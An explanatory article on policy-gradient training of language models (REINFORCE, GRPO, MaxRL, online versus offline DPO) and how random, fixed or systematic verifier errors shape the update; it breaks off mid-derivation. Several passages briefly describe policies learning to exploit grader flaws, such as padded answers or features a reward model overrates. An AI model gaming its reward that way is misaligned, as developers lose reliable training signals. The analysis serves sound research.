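# How noisy or biased rewards change what policy-gradient training reinforces

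## What does policy-gradient training do with a reward?

Policy-gradient training is a family of methods in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from scores on its own attempts. The system produces an output, a grader assigns it a number, and the training algorithm makes the output more or less probable depending on that number. Researchers have used these methods on small neural networks, simulated robots and video games, and developers of large language models now use them to improve a model's mathematics and programming. Graders make mistakes, and a mistaken score can strengthen the wrong behaviour. How much harm it does depends on how the algorithm turns scores into updates.

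The policy is the model being trained, treated as a probability distribution over outputs for a given input. For a language model, the input is a prompt and the output is a whole answer, which the model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. A rollout is one output drawn from the policy and scored by a grader, which can be a program, another model or a person. The score is a number called the reward. A verifier is an automatic grader that returns 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Training a language model on a verifier's rewards is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR).

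### The REINFORCE update

The basic rule dates from Williams (1992), in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*, who named it REINFORCE. In its simplest form, after the policy $\pi_\theta$ has produced output $y$ for input $x$ and the grader has returned reward $r$, the parameters $\theta$ change by

$$\Delta\theta = \eta \, r \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

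where $\eta$ is the learning rate, a small positive number. The gradient $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the direction in parameter space that raises the log-probability of $y$ fastest. The reward multiplies it, so a large reward means a large step in that direction, a reward of zero means no step, and a negative reward means a step backwards.

The rule follows from the aim of raising the average reward. Nobody can differentiate through a grader that is a person or a test program, but the derivative of a logarithm gives $\nabla \pi = \pi \nabla \log \pi$, and therefore

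$$\nabla_\theta \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\, r(y) = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\, r(y)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

The right-hand side is an average over outputs drawn from the policy, so the trainer can estimate it by sampling. Tedrake (2024) says in *Algorithms for Walking, Running, Swimming, Flying, and Manipulation* that this should be surprising, because the calculation needs the gradient of the policy but not the gradient of the function being optimised.

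Policy-gradient training receives the reward as a number, without the grader's reasons for giving it. Williams proved that the average update points in a direction that increases expected reward. This guarantee applies to the reward the grader actually gives, even when that reward is wrong.

### What happens to each output

Most policies of this kind end in a softmax. The model gives each possible output a real number called a logit, $z_j$, and the probability of output $j$ is $p_j = e^{z_j} / \sum_k e^{z_k}$. A language model applies the softmax token by token, but treating whole answers as the options makes the arithmetic easier to follow. Only differences between logits matter, since adding the same amount to all of them doesn't change the probabilities.

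When the policy samples output $i$, the REINFORCE step changes that output's logit by $\eta r (1 - p_i)$ and every other logit $j$ by $-\eta r p_j$ (Li, 2025, *Logit Dynamics in Softmax Policy Gradient Methods*). These changes sum to zero, so any increase in one logit is matched by an equal total decrease in the others.

The average change in logit $j$ comes from adding up the cases. With probability $p_j$ the policy draws $j$ itself, and the full contribution of that case is $\eta p_j r_j (1 - p_j)$. Each other output $i$ turns up with probability $p_i$ and contributes $-\eta p_i r_i p_j$. The total is

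$$\mathbb{E}[\Delta z_j] = \eta \, p_j \left( r_j - \bar r \right), \qquad \bar r = \sum_i p_i r_i$$

*Fast Convergence of Softmax Policy Mirror Ascent* (2024) gives the exact gradient for an output's logit in a one-step problem as the output's probability times the difference between its reward and the policy's average reward. The update therefore raises the logit only if the output's reward is above the policy's current average, so an output with a positive reward can still be pushed down. The size of the update also scales with how often the policy already produces the output.

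Take a model asked for 17 × 6, with three possible answers and a correct verifier. It answers 102 (right) a fifth of the time, 92 half the time and 112 the rest. The average reward is 0.2. With a learning rate of 1, one average update gives:

| Answer | Probability before | Reward | Reward minus average | Change in logit | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 102 | 0.20 | 1 | +0.8 | +0.16 | 0.242 |
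| 92 | 0.50 | 0 | −0.2 | −0.10 | 0.467 |
| 112 | 0.30 | 0 | −0.2 | −0.06 | 0.291 |

The probability of the right answer rises, and the probabilities of both wrong answers fall. The probability of 92 falls more than that of 112, although the verifier gave them the same score, because the policy produces 92 more often.

### Baselines and advantages

The trainer estimates the average update from samples, and the update from a single sample can differ greatly from that average. Grosse and Ba illustrate this in *CSC421/2516 Lecture 20* by shifting the rewards. With rewards of 0 for wrong and 1 for right, a wrong answer produces no update. With 10 and 11, every sampled answer becomes more likely, even the wrong ones, and right answers are reinforced only slightly more. With −10 and −9, every sampled answer becomes less likely. The ranking of the answers and the average update are the same in all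 three schemes.

The remedy is to subtract a baseline $b$, usually the average reward for the same input, from the reward before multiplying. The difference $r - b$ is called the advantage. Subtracting the baseline does not change the average update. It removes $b$ times $\sum_y \nabla \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$, and that sum is zero because the probabilities always add to 1. This argument requires that $b$ not depend on which output the policy sampled.

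In the 17 × 6 example under the 10-and-11 scheme, training without a baseline moves the logit of 102 by +8.8 when the policy draws 102 and by −2 when it draws anything else. The average move is +0.16, as before, but the standard deviation is 4.32. Subtracting the average reward of 10.2 changes the two moves to +0.64 and +0.04, which keeps the average at +0.16 but reduces the standard deviation to 0.24. Without the baseline, the trainer would need over 300 times as many samples to estimate the average move with the same precision.

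Subtracting a baseline from the reward usually helps, but not always. For example, with two possible answers, rewards of 0 and 1, and a policy that is already right 90% of the time, subtracting the average reward raises the standard deviation of the right answer's logit change from 0.03 to 0.24. Williams's theorem gave no grounds for preferring one baseline to another, and he reported only a general belief that comparing rewards with a running average worked better. Later practice has mostly supported that belief. *Getting the hang of policy gradients by reframing optimization as RL* describes a small experiment in which a policy had to find a target number from rewards that each had fresh noise added. The policy settled near the target with a running-average baseline, and learning was highly unstable without one.

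### GRPO

Much recent work on language models uses Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for training on mathematics problems. Instead of training a second network to predict the average reward, GRPO samples a group of rollouts for each prompt and compares them with one another. The advantage of rollout $i$ in a group of $G$ is

$$\hat A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

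and every token in the answer receives that same value, including any bad steps in an answer that came out right.

With eight rollouts and a verifier, the possible advantages look like this:

| Right answers out of 8 | Mean | Standard deviation | Advantage if right | Advantage if wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | 0.125 | 0.33 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.43 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
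| 4 | 0.50 | 0.50 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | 0.875 | 0.33 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 1 | 0 | 0 | – |

When all eight responses get the same reward, every advantage is zero (implementations add a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero), and the prompt contributes nothing to the policy gradient in that round. *OR Else* (2026) points out that the exact advantage values depend on a convention. The values in the table use a variance computed by dividing by $G$. Dividing by $G - 1$ instead would change the +1.73 to +1.62.

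Subtracting the group mean is nearly the same as subtracting an ordinary baseline. It slightly breaks the independence condition because the mean includes each rollout's own reward, but by itself this only multiplies the average update by 7/8. Dividing by the standard deviation changes more. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that the division gives extra weight to prompts on which the answers are nearly all right or nearly all wrong, and describes a 2025 proposal to drop it for that reason. Dropping it weakens the signal from hard prompts with only one or two successes, which may be the most valuable ones. The division also magnifies isolated verifier mistakes. If all eight answers are wrong and the verifier passes one of them, that answer gets an advantage of +2.65, the largest a group of eight can produce.

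Most implementations also use clipping, which limits how much one batch of rollouts can change a token's probability. A token stops contributing to the update once the ratio of its current probability to its probability at sampling time leaves a set range, such as 0.8 to 1.2, in the direction the advantage favours. Trainers use clipping because they often take several gradient steps on the same rollouts, but it introduces its own bias.

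A KL penalty lowers the objective more the further the policy's probabilities move from those of a reference model, usually an earlier copy of the same model. It pulls the policy back towards the reference regardless of the rewards the rollouts earned.

*Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) compared clipping with a KL penalty on seven simulated robotics tasks, using a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the best result scores 1. The average score was −0.39 with neither, 0.82 with clipping at 0.2, and 0.74 with the best KL penalty, which in that paper measured distance from the previous policy. GRPO, as described in DeepSeekMath, uses both, with a weight of 0.04 on the KL term. Some later projects omit the penalty, including *AgentMath* (2025), which did so to encourage exploration.

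### Ways for a reward to be wrong

With a verifier there are only two possible mistakes on any one rollout. A false positive is a wrong output that the verifier rewards as right, and a false negative is a right output that it scores as wrong. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, list where such mistakes come from in practice: unit tests that probe only a few corner cases, imperfect labels from people or models, and AI judges with biases that a policy can exploit. The false-positive rate is the share of wrong outputs that get through, and the false-negative rate is the share of right outputs that fail. (Youden's J combines the two into a single number.)

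These rates don't measure how the mistakes are arranged, which matters a great deal. There are three cases to distinguish.

With random noise, the grader makes errors independently on each rollout, and the chance of an error depends only on whether the output is correct. A tired teacher grading a pile of tests sometimes marks a wrong answer right or a right one wrong, but would probably grade the same test correctly on a second look. The chance of an error may differ between right and wrong answers, but all wrong answers are equally likely to be marked right.

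A fixed label error is a wrong reference answer attached to one task, like a misprint in a textbook's answer key. If the key gives 92 for 17 × 6, pupils who write 102 are marked wrong and pupils who write 92 are marked right. The error produces both false negatives and false positives, and repeating the task does not average them out.

Systematic error depends on some feature of the input or output, so the policy can learn to trigger or avoid it. If an examiner gives higher marks to longer essays, pupils will notice and write longer essays. Padding raises the mark on every question the examiner grades, whereas the misprint affects only one. Similarly, a set of unit tests that never tries an empty list as input will pass any program whose only fault is crashing on empty lists.

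Three graders could each be wrong on 10% of rollouts, each in a different one of these ways, and someone who only counted mistakes in a spot check would rate them equal.

### Rewards act only on what the policy samples

DeepSeekMath calls the multiplier on each output's log-probability gradient a "gradient coefficient". In supervised fine-tuning, where a model imitates chosen examples, the coefficient is 1 for every example. In policy-gradient training, the examples are the policy's own outputs, and the reward or advantage sets each one's coefficient. The reward therefore weights outputs the policy has already produced and cannot supply an answer that the policy failed to produce.

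This is a severe limit for rare outputs. An answer with probability 0.001 has about a 0.8% chance of appearing in a group of eight rollouts, and about a 6% chance in the groups of 64 that DeepSeekMath used. Training can't reward the answer until the policy samples it. In Rad and colleagues' mathematical model of RLVR, a type of solution that starts with zero probability stays at zero. The same limit applies to the grader's errors. If a verifier would wrongly pass some bizarre answer, that flaw does no harm as long as the policy never gives the answer.

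Updating on a sampled output also changes the logits of the outputs that were not sampled. In the 17 × 6 example with the baseline in place, drawing 92 gives an advantage of −0.2, which lowers the logit of 92 by 0.10 and raises the other two. The logit of 112 rises by 0.06, although 112 is wrong and the policy did not draw it. Over many samples, the changes average out to the fall shown in the table, but every single update includes these side effects.

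Shared parameters also spread the effect from one input to another. Zabounidis, Siegelmann and colleagues (2026), in *Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms*, studied game-playing agents with actions that are useless in most places and essential in a few, such as descending a staircase. An agent in a corridor with no stairs learns to avoid "descend". Because the network represents the corridor and the staircase in similar ways, the probability of "descend" also falls at the staircase, before the agent has ever been there or had that action scored there. In a simplified model with linear features, they proved that this probability can fall exponentially with the number of training steps.

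## When does policy-gradient training act like supervised learning on labels?

In the simplest case, policy-gradient training and supervised learning update the model in the same direction and differ only in the size of the update. This holds even though supervised learning gives the model the right answer to every training input, while policy-gradient training only scores the answer the model produces.

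That case is classification, treated as a one-step problem. The input $x$ is an image, the model's action is to name a class, and the reward is 1 if the class matches the label $y$ and 0 otherwise. The expected reward is then just the probability that the model names the label, $p = \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$, and policy-gradient training follows the gradient of $p$. Supervised classifiers usually minimise the cross-entropy loss, $-\log p$, so they follow the gradient of $\log p$. The derivative of the logarithm connects the two:

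$$\nabla_\theta \, p = p \, \nabla_\theta \log p$$

The expected policy-gradient update is therefore the cross-entropy update multiplied by the current probability of the label. With a softmax and a learning rate of 1, cross-entropy raises the label's logit by $1 - p$, and policy gradient raises it by $p(1 - p)$:

| Probability of the label | Cross-entropy change in its logit | Policy-gradient change in its logit |
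|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | +0.999 | +0.001 |
| 0.1 | +0.90 | +0.09 |
| 0.9 | +0.10 | +0.09 |

The policy gradient on the correct label's logit is the same whether the model gives that label a probability of 0.1 or 0.9, while the cross-entropy gradient is nine times larger at 0.1. This difference matters most when the model starts with almost no chance of being right. With two classes, a learning rate of 0.1 and a starting probability of 0.001, exact cross-entropy updates raise the label's probability to 0.5 in about 40 steps, while exact policy-gradient updates take about 5,000.

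*Similarities between policy gradient methods in reinforcement learning and supervised learning* (Benhamou, 2019) proves that policy gradient can be written as supervised learning with discounted rewards in place of the true labels. *An Invitation to Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Jaeger and Geiger, 2023) derives cross-entropy from an accuracy reward by replacing the label's probability $p$ with $\log p$, arguing that the logarithm does not change the optimum. That holds if the network can give every label a probability of 1. No network can do so if two copies of the same image have different labels, and the average of $p$ and the average of $\log p$ then have different optima.

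### Conditions for the likeness

Policy-gradient training acts like supervised learning on labels only if each decision takes one step, the reward function stays fixed, and the current policy generates enough samples to cover the relevant actions.

In a one-step problem, the model's answer has no effect on its next input. Driving is different, as Jaeger and Geiger show. A network that learns from expert drivers sees only cars near the centre of the lane, so once it drifts, it meets views that were not in its training data and makes worse mistakes. A language model also makes a sequence of decisions, since each token becomes part of the input to the next. The identity still holds if we treat the whole answer as one action and let $p$ be the pass rate, the total probability of all correct answers. But there is no longer a single label to imitate. Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective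 of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, show that the gradient of $\log p$ is then an average over correct answers, weighted by how often the policy already gives each one. If the model usually reaches the right answer by an ugly method, training will mostly reinforce that method, whereas a supervised learner would copy the method used in the reference solution.

A class label also stays fixed while the model trains. If a developer retrains the reward model halfway through, or human graders become stricter, the same answer can receive a reward of 1 early in training and 0 later, so no single set of labels corresponds to the whole run.

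Sampling matters because a label carries more information than a reward. A label rules out every other class, while a reward of 0 rules out only the class that the model sampled. The policy-gradient estimate is correct on average with any number of samples, but a model with a 10% pass rate will produce no right answer in 43% of groups of eight, and a model with a 1% pass rate will produce none in 92%. With 0/1 rewards, those groups produce no update in GRPO or in REINFORCE without a baseline. Jaeger and Geiger give the extreme example of a beginner playing chess against a grandmaster-level program. The beginner loses every game, so every move looks equally bad. Davis and Recht conclude that no version of policy gradient, however sophisticated, can avoid this problem.

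If the answers come from a fixed distribution $\mu$, such as a stored dataset, and the trainer applies the REINFORCE formula without correcting for this, the expected update is $\mu(y) \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$. The multiplier $\mu(y)$ stays fixed as the policy learns. With rewards of 0 and 1, this is supervised learning on the stored answers that passed.

Negative rewards on stored data are more dangerous. When a policy trains on its own fresh samples, a penalised answer becomes less likely, so it is sampled and penalised less often. A stored answer keeps appearing at the same rate however unlikely it becomes under the policy, and its log-probability can fall without limit. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) describes the result as a catastrophic failure of the model and notes that deleting the negative examples prevents it. *Performance, Efficiency and Collapse* (2026)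 defends policy-gradient training on stored programs by arguing that a language model pretrained on human code remains close to the humans who wrote the dataset, which makes the data effectively on-policy. That seems reasonable at the start of training but less so once the policy has changed.

### Training only on answers that passed

A common way to improve a language model is to sample several answers, discard those that fail a check, and fine-tune on the rest as if they were demonstrations. Researchers call this rejection sampling or filtered imitation. It looks like supervised learning, but it is also REINFORCE with no baseline, because each answer's gradient is multiplied by a reward of 1 if the answer passes and 0 if it fails.

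Xiong, Yao and colleagues (2025) found in *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning* that RAFT, which trains only on rewarded samples, was competitive with GRPO and PPO on reasoning tasks.

The equivalence with on-policy REINFORCE requires new samples after every update. *On-Policy Supervised Fine-Tuning for Efficient Reasoning* (2026) tested how much this matters when training a model to reason more briefly. Both versions of the training sampled eight answers per question and kept only correct ones of at most 3,500 tokens. One version resampled from the current policy throughout. The other generated enough data for 50 steps, trained on it for one pass, and repeated this seven times. With fresh samples, the model quickly learned to write shorter answers and kept its accuracy. With stale samples, its answers became only modestly shorter and it lost a substantial amount of accuracy.

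*Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) proves that fine-tuning on filtered answers from a fixed reference model maximises a lower bound on expected reward. The proof uses the inequality $u \ge 1 + \log u$, where $u$ is the ratio of the policy's probability to the reference model's. The bound is tight when $u = 1$. It loosens as the policy moves away from the reference model, so improving the bound guarantees less about the reward.

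### Removing the probability weight

Filtered imitation has two versions. If $K$ of a prompt's $N$ rollouts pass, the trainer can divide the sum of the passing answers' gradients by $N$ or by $K$. Dividing by $N$ gives ordinary REINFORCE, while dividing by $K$ gives a prompt with one success in eight rollouts the same total weight as a prompt with seven. Dividing by $K$ therefore offsets the factor of the pass probability $p$, but only partly when success is rare, because a prompt whose rollouts all fail still contributes nothing.

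Tajwar and colleagues (2026), in *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning*, built a method on this change, which they call MaxRL. Their starting point is that a supervised learner would maximise $\log p$, and that

$$\log p = -\sum_{k=1}^{\infty} \frac{(1-p)^k}{k}$$

where $(1-p)^k$ is the chance that $k$ independent attempts all fail. Ordinary reinforcement learning keeps only the first term, $-(1-p)$. The later terms matter when success is rare.

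The effect of dividing by $K$ takes two steps to derive. When at least one rollout passes, the average gradient over the passing rollouts has expected value $\nabla_\theta \log p$. The chance that at least one passes is $1 - (1-p)^N$. The expected update is the product of the two, and since $\nabla_\theta \log p = \nabla_\theta p / p$,

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{update}] = \frac{1 - (1-p)^N}{p} \, \nabla_\theta \, p$$

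As $N$ grows, the multiplier approaches $1/p$ and the update becomes the cross-entropy update. In REINFORCE, more rollouts only make the estimate less noisy. In MaxRL they also change the objective, bringing it closer to maximum likelihood. The multipliers on $\nabla_\theta p$ compare as follows:

| Pass rate | REINFORCE | GRPO | MaxRL with 16 rollouts | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1 | 10.1 | 14.9 | 100 |
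| 0.1 | 1 | 3.3 | 8.1 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 3.3 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

(The practical version of MaxRL also subtracts a baseline and skips prompts with no successes, which makes 16 rollouts behave like 15 in this formula.)

Tajwar and colleagues tested the theory on ImageNet, an image-classification dataset, where they could compare against exact cross-entropy training. They trained the same kind of network with cross-entropy, REINFORCE and MaxRL, giving the last two a reward of 1 for the right class. REINFORCE made no meaningful progress from its low initial pass rate, even with a very large number of samples per image. MaxRL closely tracked cross-entropy once it had enough samples. This is consistent with the 40-step and 5,000-step calculation above.

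MaxRL also did well on language models. On a fixed set of school mathematics problems, GRPO and a plain REINFORCE variant reached their best accuracy after about 10 passes through the data. MaxRL started more slowly, overtook them at about 30 passes and was still improving at 50. With two larger models, each tested on four mathematics benchmarks, MaxRL matched or beat GRPO in all eight combinations. In seven of them, it was also better at finding at least one right answer in many attempts.

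Davis and Recht had been more sceptical, and saw no reason to prefer any such objective to the plain pass rate. They showed that REINFORCE, rejection sampling and GRPO each maximise an increasing function of the pass rate: respectively, the pass rate itself, roughly its logarithm, and roughly the arcsine of its square root. All three functions reach their maximum when every answer is correct. The ImageNet result is a good counterargument on speed, because a shared optimum is little use to a method that never gets near it. Davis and Recht's argument also assumes that a policy can be right every time, which is impossible when labels are inconsistent.

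### When the labels disagree

Suppose a question has two possible answers, A and B, and the label comes up A 60% of the time and B 40%, drawn afresh at each visit. Let $p$ be the model's probability of answering A. The average cross-entropy loss is

$$-0.6 \log p - 0.4 \log (1 - p)$$

and setting its derivative to zero gives $0.6/p = 0.4/(1-p)$, so $p = 0.6$. The model learns the label frequencies. The average reward is

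$$0.6\,p + 0.4\,(1 - p) = 0.4 + 0.2\,p$$

which keeps rising all the way to $p = 1$. Policy-gradient training moves towards always answering A.

| Probability of A | Cross-entropy change in A's logit | Policy-gradient change in A's logit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | +0.10 | +0.050 |
| 0.6 | 0 | +0.048 |
| 0.9 | −0.30 | +0.018 |

Policy gradient is maximizing expected reward here, as intended. A model that always answers A earns a reward 60% of the time, while one that answers A and B in a 60/40 mix earns one only 52% of the time ($0.6^2 + 0.4^2$).

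Policy-gradient training pushes the policy toward always giving the majority label, which helps if A is correct and the B labels are mistakes. Errors on 40% of labels shrink the average update to a fifth of its size with clean labels, but the policy still moves toward always answering A. A cross-entropy model would answer B in 40% of samples, although its most likely answer would still be A. If B is correct and 60% of the labels are wrong, policy-gradient training moves the policy toward always giving the wrong answer, whereas the cross-entropy model still gives the right one in 40% of samples.

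With more than two possible answers, training can favor the right answer even when most labels are wrong. If the right answer gets 40% of the labels and three wrong answers get 20% each, the average update still leads the policy to the right answer. If the wrong 60% all name the same answer, it leads to that answer instead. In either case, a policy that starts out almost certain of a different answer could take a very long time to get there. These results also assume that the label is redrawn each time the prompt is used. If a label error is fixed, policy-gradient training and supervised learning both get a consistent wrong target.

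GRPO also ends up at always A in the two-answer case. Switching the label from A to B reverses the sign of every advantage in the group, so the 60% of A labels outweigh the 40% of B labels. MaxRL settles very close to 60/40 if all the rollouts in a group share the same drawn label. If the grader draws a new label for each rollout, MaxRL maximises $\log(0.4 + 0.2p)$ and moves to always A. A KL penalty keeps the policy from reaching always A, but the policy can still end up close. With raw rewards, a penalty weight of 0.04 and an evenly split reference model, the optimum multiplies the odds of A by $e^{0.2/0.04}$, or about 148, which gives A a probability of 99.3%.

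Sometimes the minority label reflects a real preference, as when 40% of people prefer B, and a different reward can preserve that split. *SanSi* (2026), which trains a model to choose among options, subtracts the model's own probability for the chosen answer from the reward. If the model chooses A with probability $p$, then A earns $0.6 - p$ on average and B earns $0.4 - (1-p)$, and both are zero at $p = 0.6$. The expected update is proportional to the gradient of the Brier score, a standard measure of probability forecasts that is best when the forecast matches the true frequencies. Over three runs, this version was within a percentage point of supervised training on accuracy, and its stated probabilities were better calibrated each time.

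*Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) describes a method called DFT, which multiplies the supervised loss on each token by the model's current probability for that token. This puts the factor of $p$ back in, the opposite of what MaxRL does. On 60/40 labels, it would make a supervised learner favour the majority too. The factor protects the model from wrong labels that have low probability under the model, but it also makes it harder to learn right answers that have low probability. The probability alone isn't enough to distinguish the two cases during training.

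MaxRL runs into this problem when a verifier makes mistakes on individual rollouts. Its formula gives a lone success in a group of 16 an advantage of 15, compared with 1 for each success in a group with eight, so a wrong answer that is the only one to pass is strongly reinforced. If all 16 answers are wrong and the verifier flips each verdict with a 10% chance, there is an 81% chance that at least one passes. Budianu and Bejar tested MaxRL with verifier errors on an arithmetic puzzle, using a small language model, in *MaxRL with Imperfect Reward Signals on Countdown*, a 2026 Stanford student report. Flipping 10% of verdicts during training cut the model's accuracy on a single attempt from 51.3% to 29.8%, but the chance of at least one right answer in 32 attempts fell only from 78% to 74%. Each configuration had a single training run and the report gives no matching figures for other methods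 under noise, so it is only weak evidence that MaxRL is more sensitive to verifier errors than REINFORCE or GRPO.

### Why online training often beats offline training

Developers can train a policy on human preferences between pairs of answers either offline or online. Offline training adjusts the policy directly to favour the preferred answers in the dataset. Online training first fits a reward model to the same preferences, then uses it to score new answers from the policy. Online training usually works better, which is odd because the reward model contains no information that wasn't in the preferences.

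*All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) proved that the two routes should end at the same policy under ideal conditions, which include perfect optimisation and policies and reward models that can express the same set of functions. The paper then compared the routes on summarising online posts. Both used Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which raises the probability of the preferred answer in a pair relative to the other. The online version drew 25 new summaries per post, ranked them with the reward model, and trained on the best and worst.

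In a later version of *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, the offline-trained model's summaries had a 49.7% win rate against human-written ones, with GPT-4o as the judge. A second pass over the offline data raised this to 52.2%. Online training from the same starting point reached 56.1%, and online training on top of the offline model reached 59.3%. The comparisons matched the number of gradient steps, so extra steps don't explain the advantage of online training. The amount of online data didn't seem to explain it either, because nearly tripling the number of prompts barely helped.

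Swamy and colleagues favour the explanation that judging a summary is simpler than writing one. A limited set of preferences can then be enough to train a good reward model but not enough to train a good policy directly, and online training uses the reward model to improve the policy. They found that a reward model much smaller than the policy picked out good summaries about as well as a full-sized one. They also predicted that online training would lose its advantage on tasks where judging is as hard as writing. With two-word summaries, online training scored 23.2% against 21.9% offline. When the score measured word overlap with a hidden reference summary, which nobody can judge without knowing the reference, online training gave no improvement. Both results fit the prediction, although cutting a summary to two words also changes the task in many other ways. The claim is only that this explanation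 survived tests that the rival explanations did not.

*Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026), a survey, notes that online updates can also expose mistakes in how the current policy ranks answers, which a fixed set of comparisons might never reveal. Swamy and colleagues object that this doesn't explain why fresh samples would help when the new labels come from a reward model that learned from the old data.

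Online training does not always have the advantage. *CroCo* (2026), a study of preference training across languages, compared offline and online DPO, using an outside reward model to score both. Offline training improved on the baseline by about 0.6 by step 200 and stayed there, while online training remained within 0.2 of the baseline and was much less stable. *CroCo* attributes this to a feedback loop in which the policy learns to exploit features that the reward model scores too highly. This explanation fits how the two methods use a reward model, though the comparison doesn't prove it. In offline training, the reward model's errors affect only the answers already in the dataset, whereas in online training the policy can learn to produce more of the kinds of answer that the reward model overrates.

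## What do randomly wrong rewards do to the update?

Random noise gives the policy nothing to exploit, because the chance of an error depends only on whether the answer is right. The noise makes the average update smaller and each individual update less reliable. If errors are frequent enough, the average update favors wrong answers.

### The average update shrinks by a factor of J

Suppose a verifier fails right answers at a constant rate $\delta_N$ and passes wrong answers at a constant rate $\delta_P$. A right answer then earns $1 - \delta_N$ on average, and a wrong answer earns $\delta_P$. If $r^*(y)$ is the oracle reward, meaning the reward a perfect grader would give answer $y$, then

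$$\mathbb{E}[r \mid y] = \delta_P + J \, r^*(y), \qquad J = 1 - \delta_N - \delta_P$$

This $J$ is Youden's J, the true-positive rate minus the false-positive rate, which Youden proposed in 1950 for rating diagnostic tests. Every answer receives the constant $\delta_P$, so subtracting the average reward removes it. What remains is

$$\mathbb{E}[r \mid y] - \bar r = J \left( r^*(y) - \bar r^* \right)$$

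The expected gradient is therefore $J$ times the gradient that a perfect verifier would give. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, notes that this scaling is exact when the trainer only subtracts the mean reward. GRPO also divides by the standard deviation, which adds another factor.

Take a false-negative rate of 0.2 and a false-positive rate of 0.3, so $J = 0.5$. For the model asked for 17 × 6, the right answer now earns 0.8 on average, each wrong answer earns 0.3, and the policy's average reward is 0.4. With a learning rate of 1, the average logit changes are:

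| Answer | Probability | Average reward | Minus the policy's average | Change in logit | Change with a perfect verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 102 (right) | 0.20 | 0.8 | +0.4 | +0.08 | +0.16 |
| 92 | 0.50 | 0.3 | −0.1 | −0.05 | −0.10 |
| 112 | 0.30 | 0.3 | −0.1 | −0.03 | −0.06 |

Every change is exactly half its former size, and none has switched sign.

The verifier in this example is wrong on 28% of rollouts at the start. Once the policy is right 90% of the time, the same verifier is wrong on only 21%, although $J$ is unchanged. A verifier that marked every answer wrong would be mistaken on just 20% of rollouts at the start, but its $J$ would be 0 and the policy would learn nothing from it.

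The same factor appears in supervised learning, where *Learning in the Presence of Corruption* (2015) derives a correction for randomly flipped binary labels that divides by one minus the sum of the two flip rates. A trainer who knew a verifier's error rates could likewise divide the rewards by $J$, but this would magnify the random variation as much as the signal.

### How many more samples?

A trainer estimates the average update from a limited number of rollouts. If the average update with a perfect verifier has size $g$ and a single rollout's update varies around its average with standard deviation $s$, then averaging over $n$ rollouts gives

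$$\text{signal-to-noise ratio} = \frac{J g}{s / \sqrt{n}} = \frac{J g \sqrt{n}}{s}$$

To keep this ratio constant as $J$ falls, $n$ must grow in proportion to $1/J^2$. A verifier with $J = 0.5$ needs about four times as many rollouts as a perfect one, and one with $J = 0.1$ needs about a hundred times as many.

If updates were exact, halving their size would only double the number of training steps needed. When updates are estimated from sampled rollouts, doubling the steps at the same batch size recovers the lost progress but also doubles the accumulated random variance. Doubling the rollouts per step as well brings the variance back to its original level, so training needs four times as many rollouts in total.

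The $1/J^2$ rule also assumes that wrong rewards leave $s$ unchanged, which is roughly true when the policy is right about half the time and can be badly wrong otherwise. Suppose the log-probability gradient has about the same size for right and wrong answers, and that noise dominates any single update. The variance of the update is then proportional to the variance of the rewards. For three verifiers that all have $J = 0.5$, the number of rollouts needed, relative to a perfect verifier, is:

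| Policy's pass rate | 20% false negatives, 30% false positives | 50% false negatives only | 50% false positives only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 86 | 2.0 | 101 |
| 0.20 | 6.0 | 2.3 | 6.0 |
| 0.50 | 4.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| 0.99 | 66 | 101 | 2.0 |

On a hard prompt, a perfect verifier's rewards are nearly all 0, so even a modest rate of false positives can outnumber the rare true successes. False negatives do little harm there, because the policy produces few correct answers for the verifier to reject. On an easy prompt, false negatives are the more harmful error. So $J$ fixes the size of the average update, but how hard that update is to detect depends on which errors the verifier makes and how good the policy already is.

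Even when rewards are correct, the update can become harder to distinguish from noise late in training. Han and Yang (2026) calculated the ratio of noise to signal for simple control systems in *Non-Uniform Noise-to-Signal Ratio in the REINFORCE Policy-Gradient Estimator*, and found that it typically rises as the policy approaches its best setting. They studied continuous actions and used no baseline, so the numbers don't carry over to language models.

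### What happens over a whole GRPO run

Rad and colleagues worked out how the probability of a wrong answer, $p$, changes over a GRPO run with random verifier errors. Their model considers one prompt at a time and groups the possible answers into a small number of recurring solution types, some right and some wrong. It makes several simplifying assumptions:

- The verifier's error rates are the same for every right answer and the same for every wrong answer. (A policy that learns which wrong answers pass would break this.)
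- Each update equals its exact average, as if the groups were infinitely large.
- Steps are small enough that clipping never takes effect.
- The policy already produces right answers some of the time.

The average reward in this model is $q = 1 - \delta_N - Jp$, and the standard deviation of the rewards is $\sigma(p) = \sqrt{q(1-q)}$. GRPO divides by this standard deviation, so the gap between the average advantage of a right answer and that of a wrong answer is

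$$\mathbb{E}[\hat A \mid \text{right}] - \mathbb{E}[\hat A \mid \text{wrong}] = \frac{J}{\sigma(p)}$$

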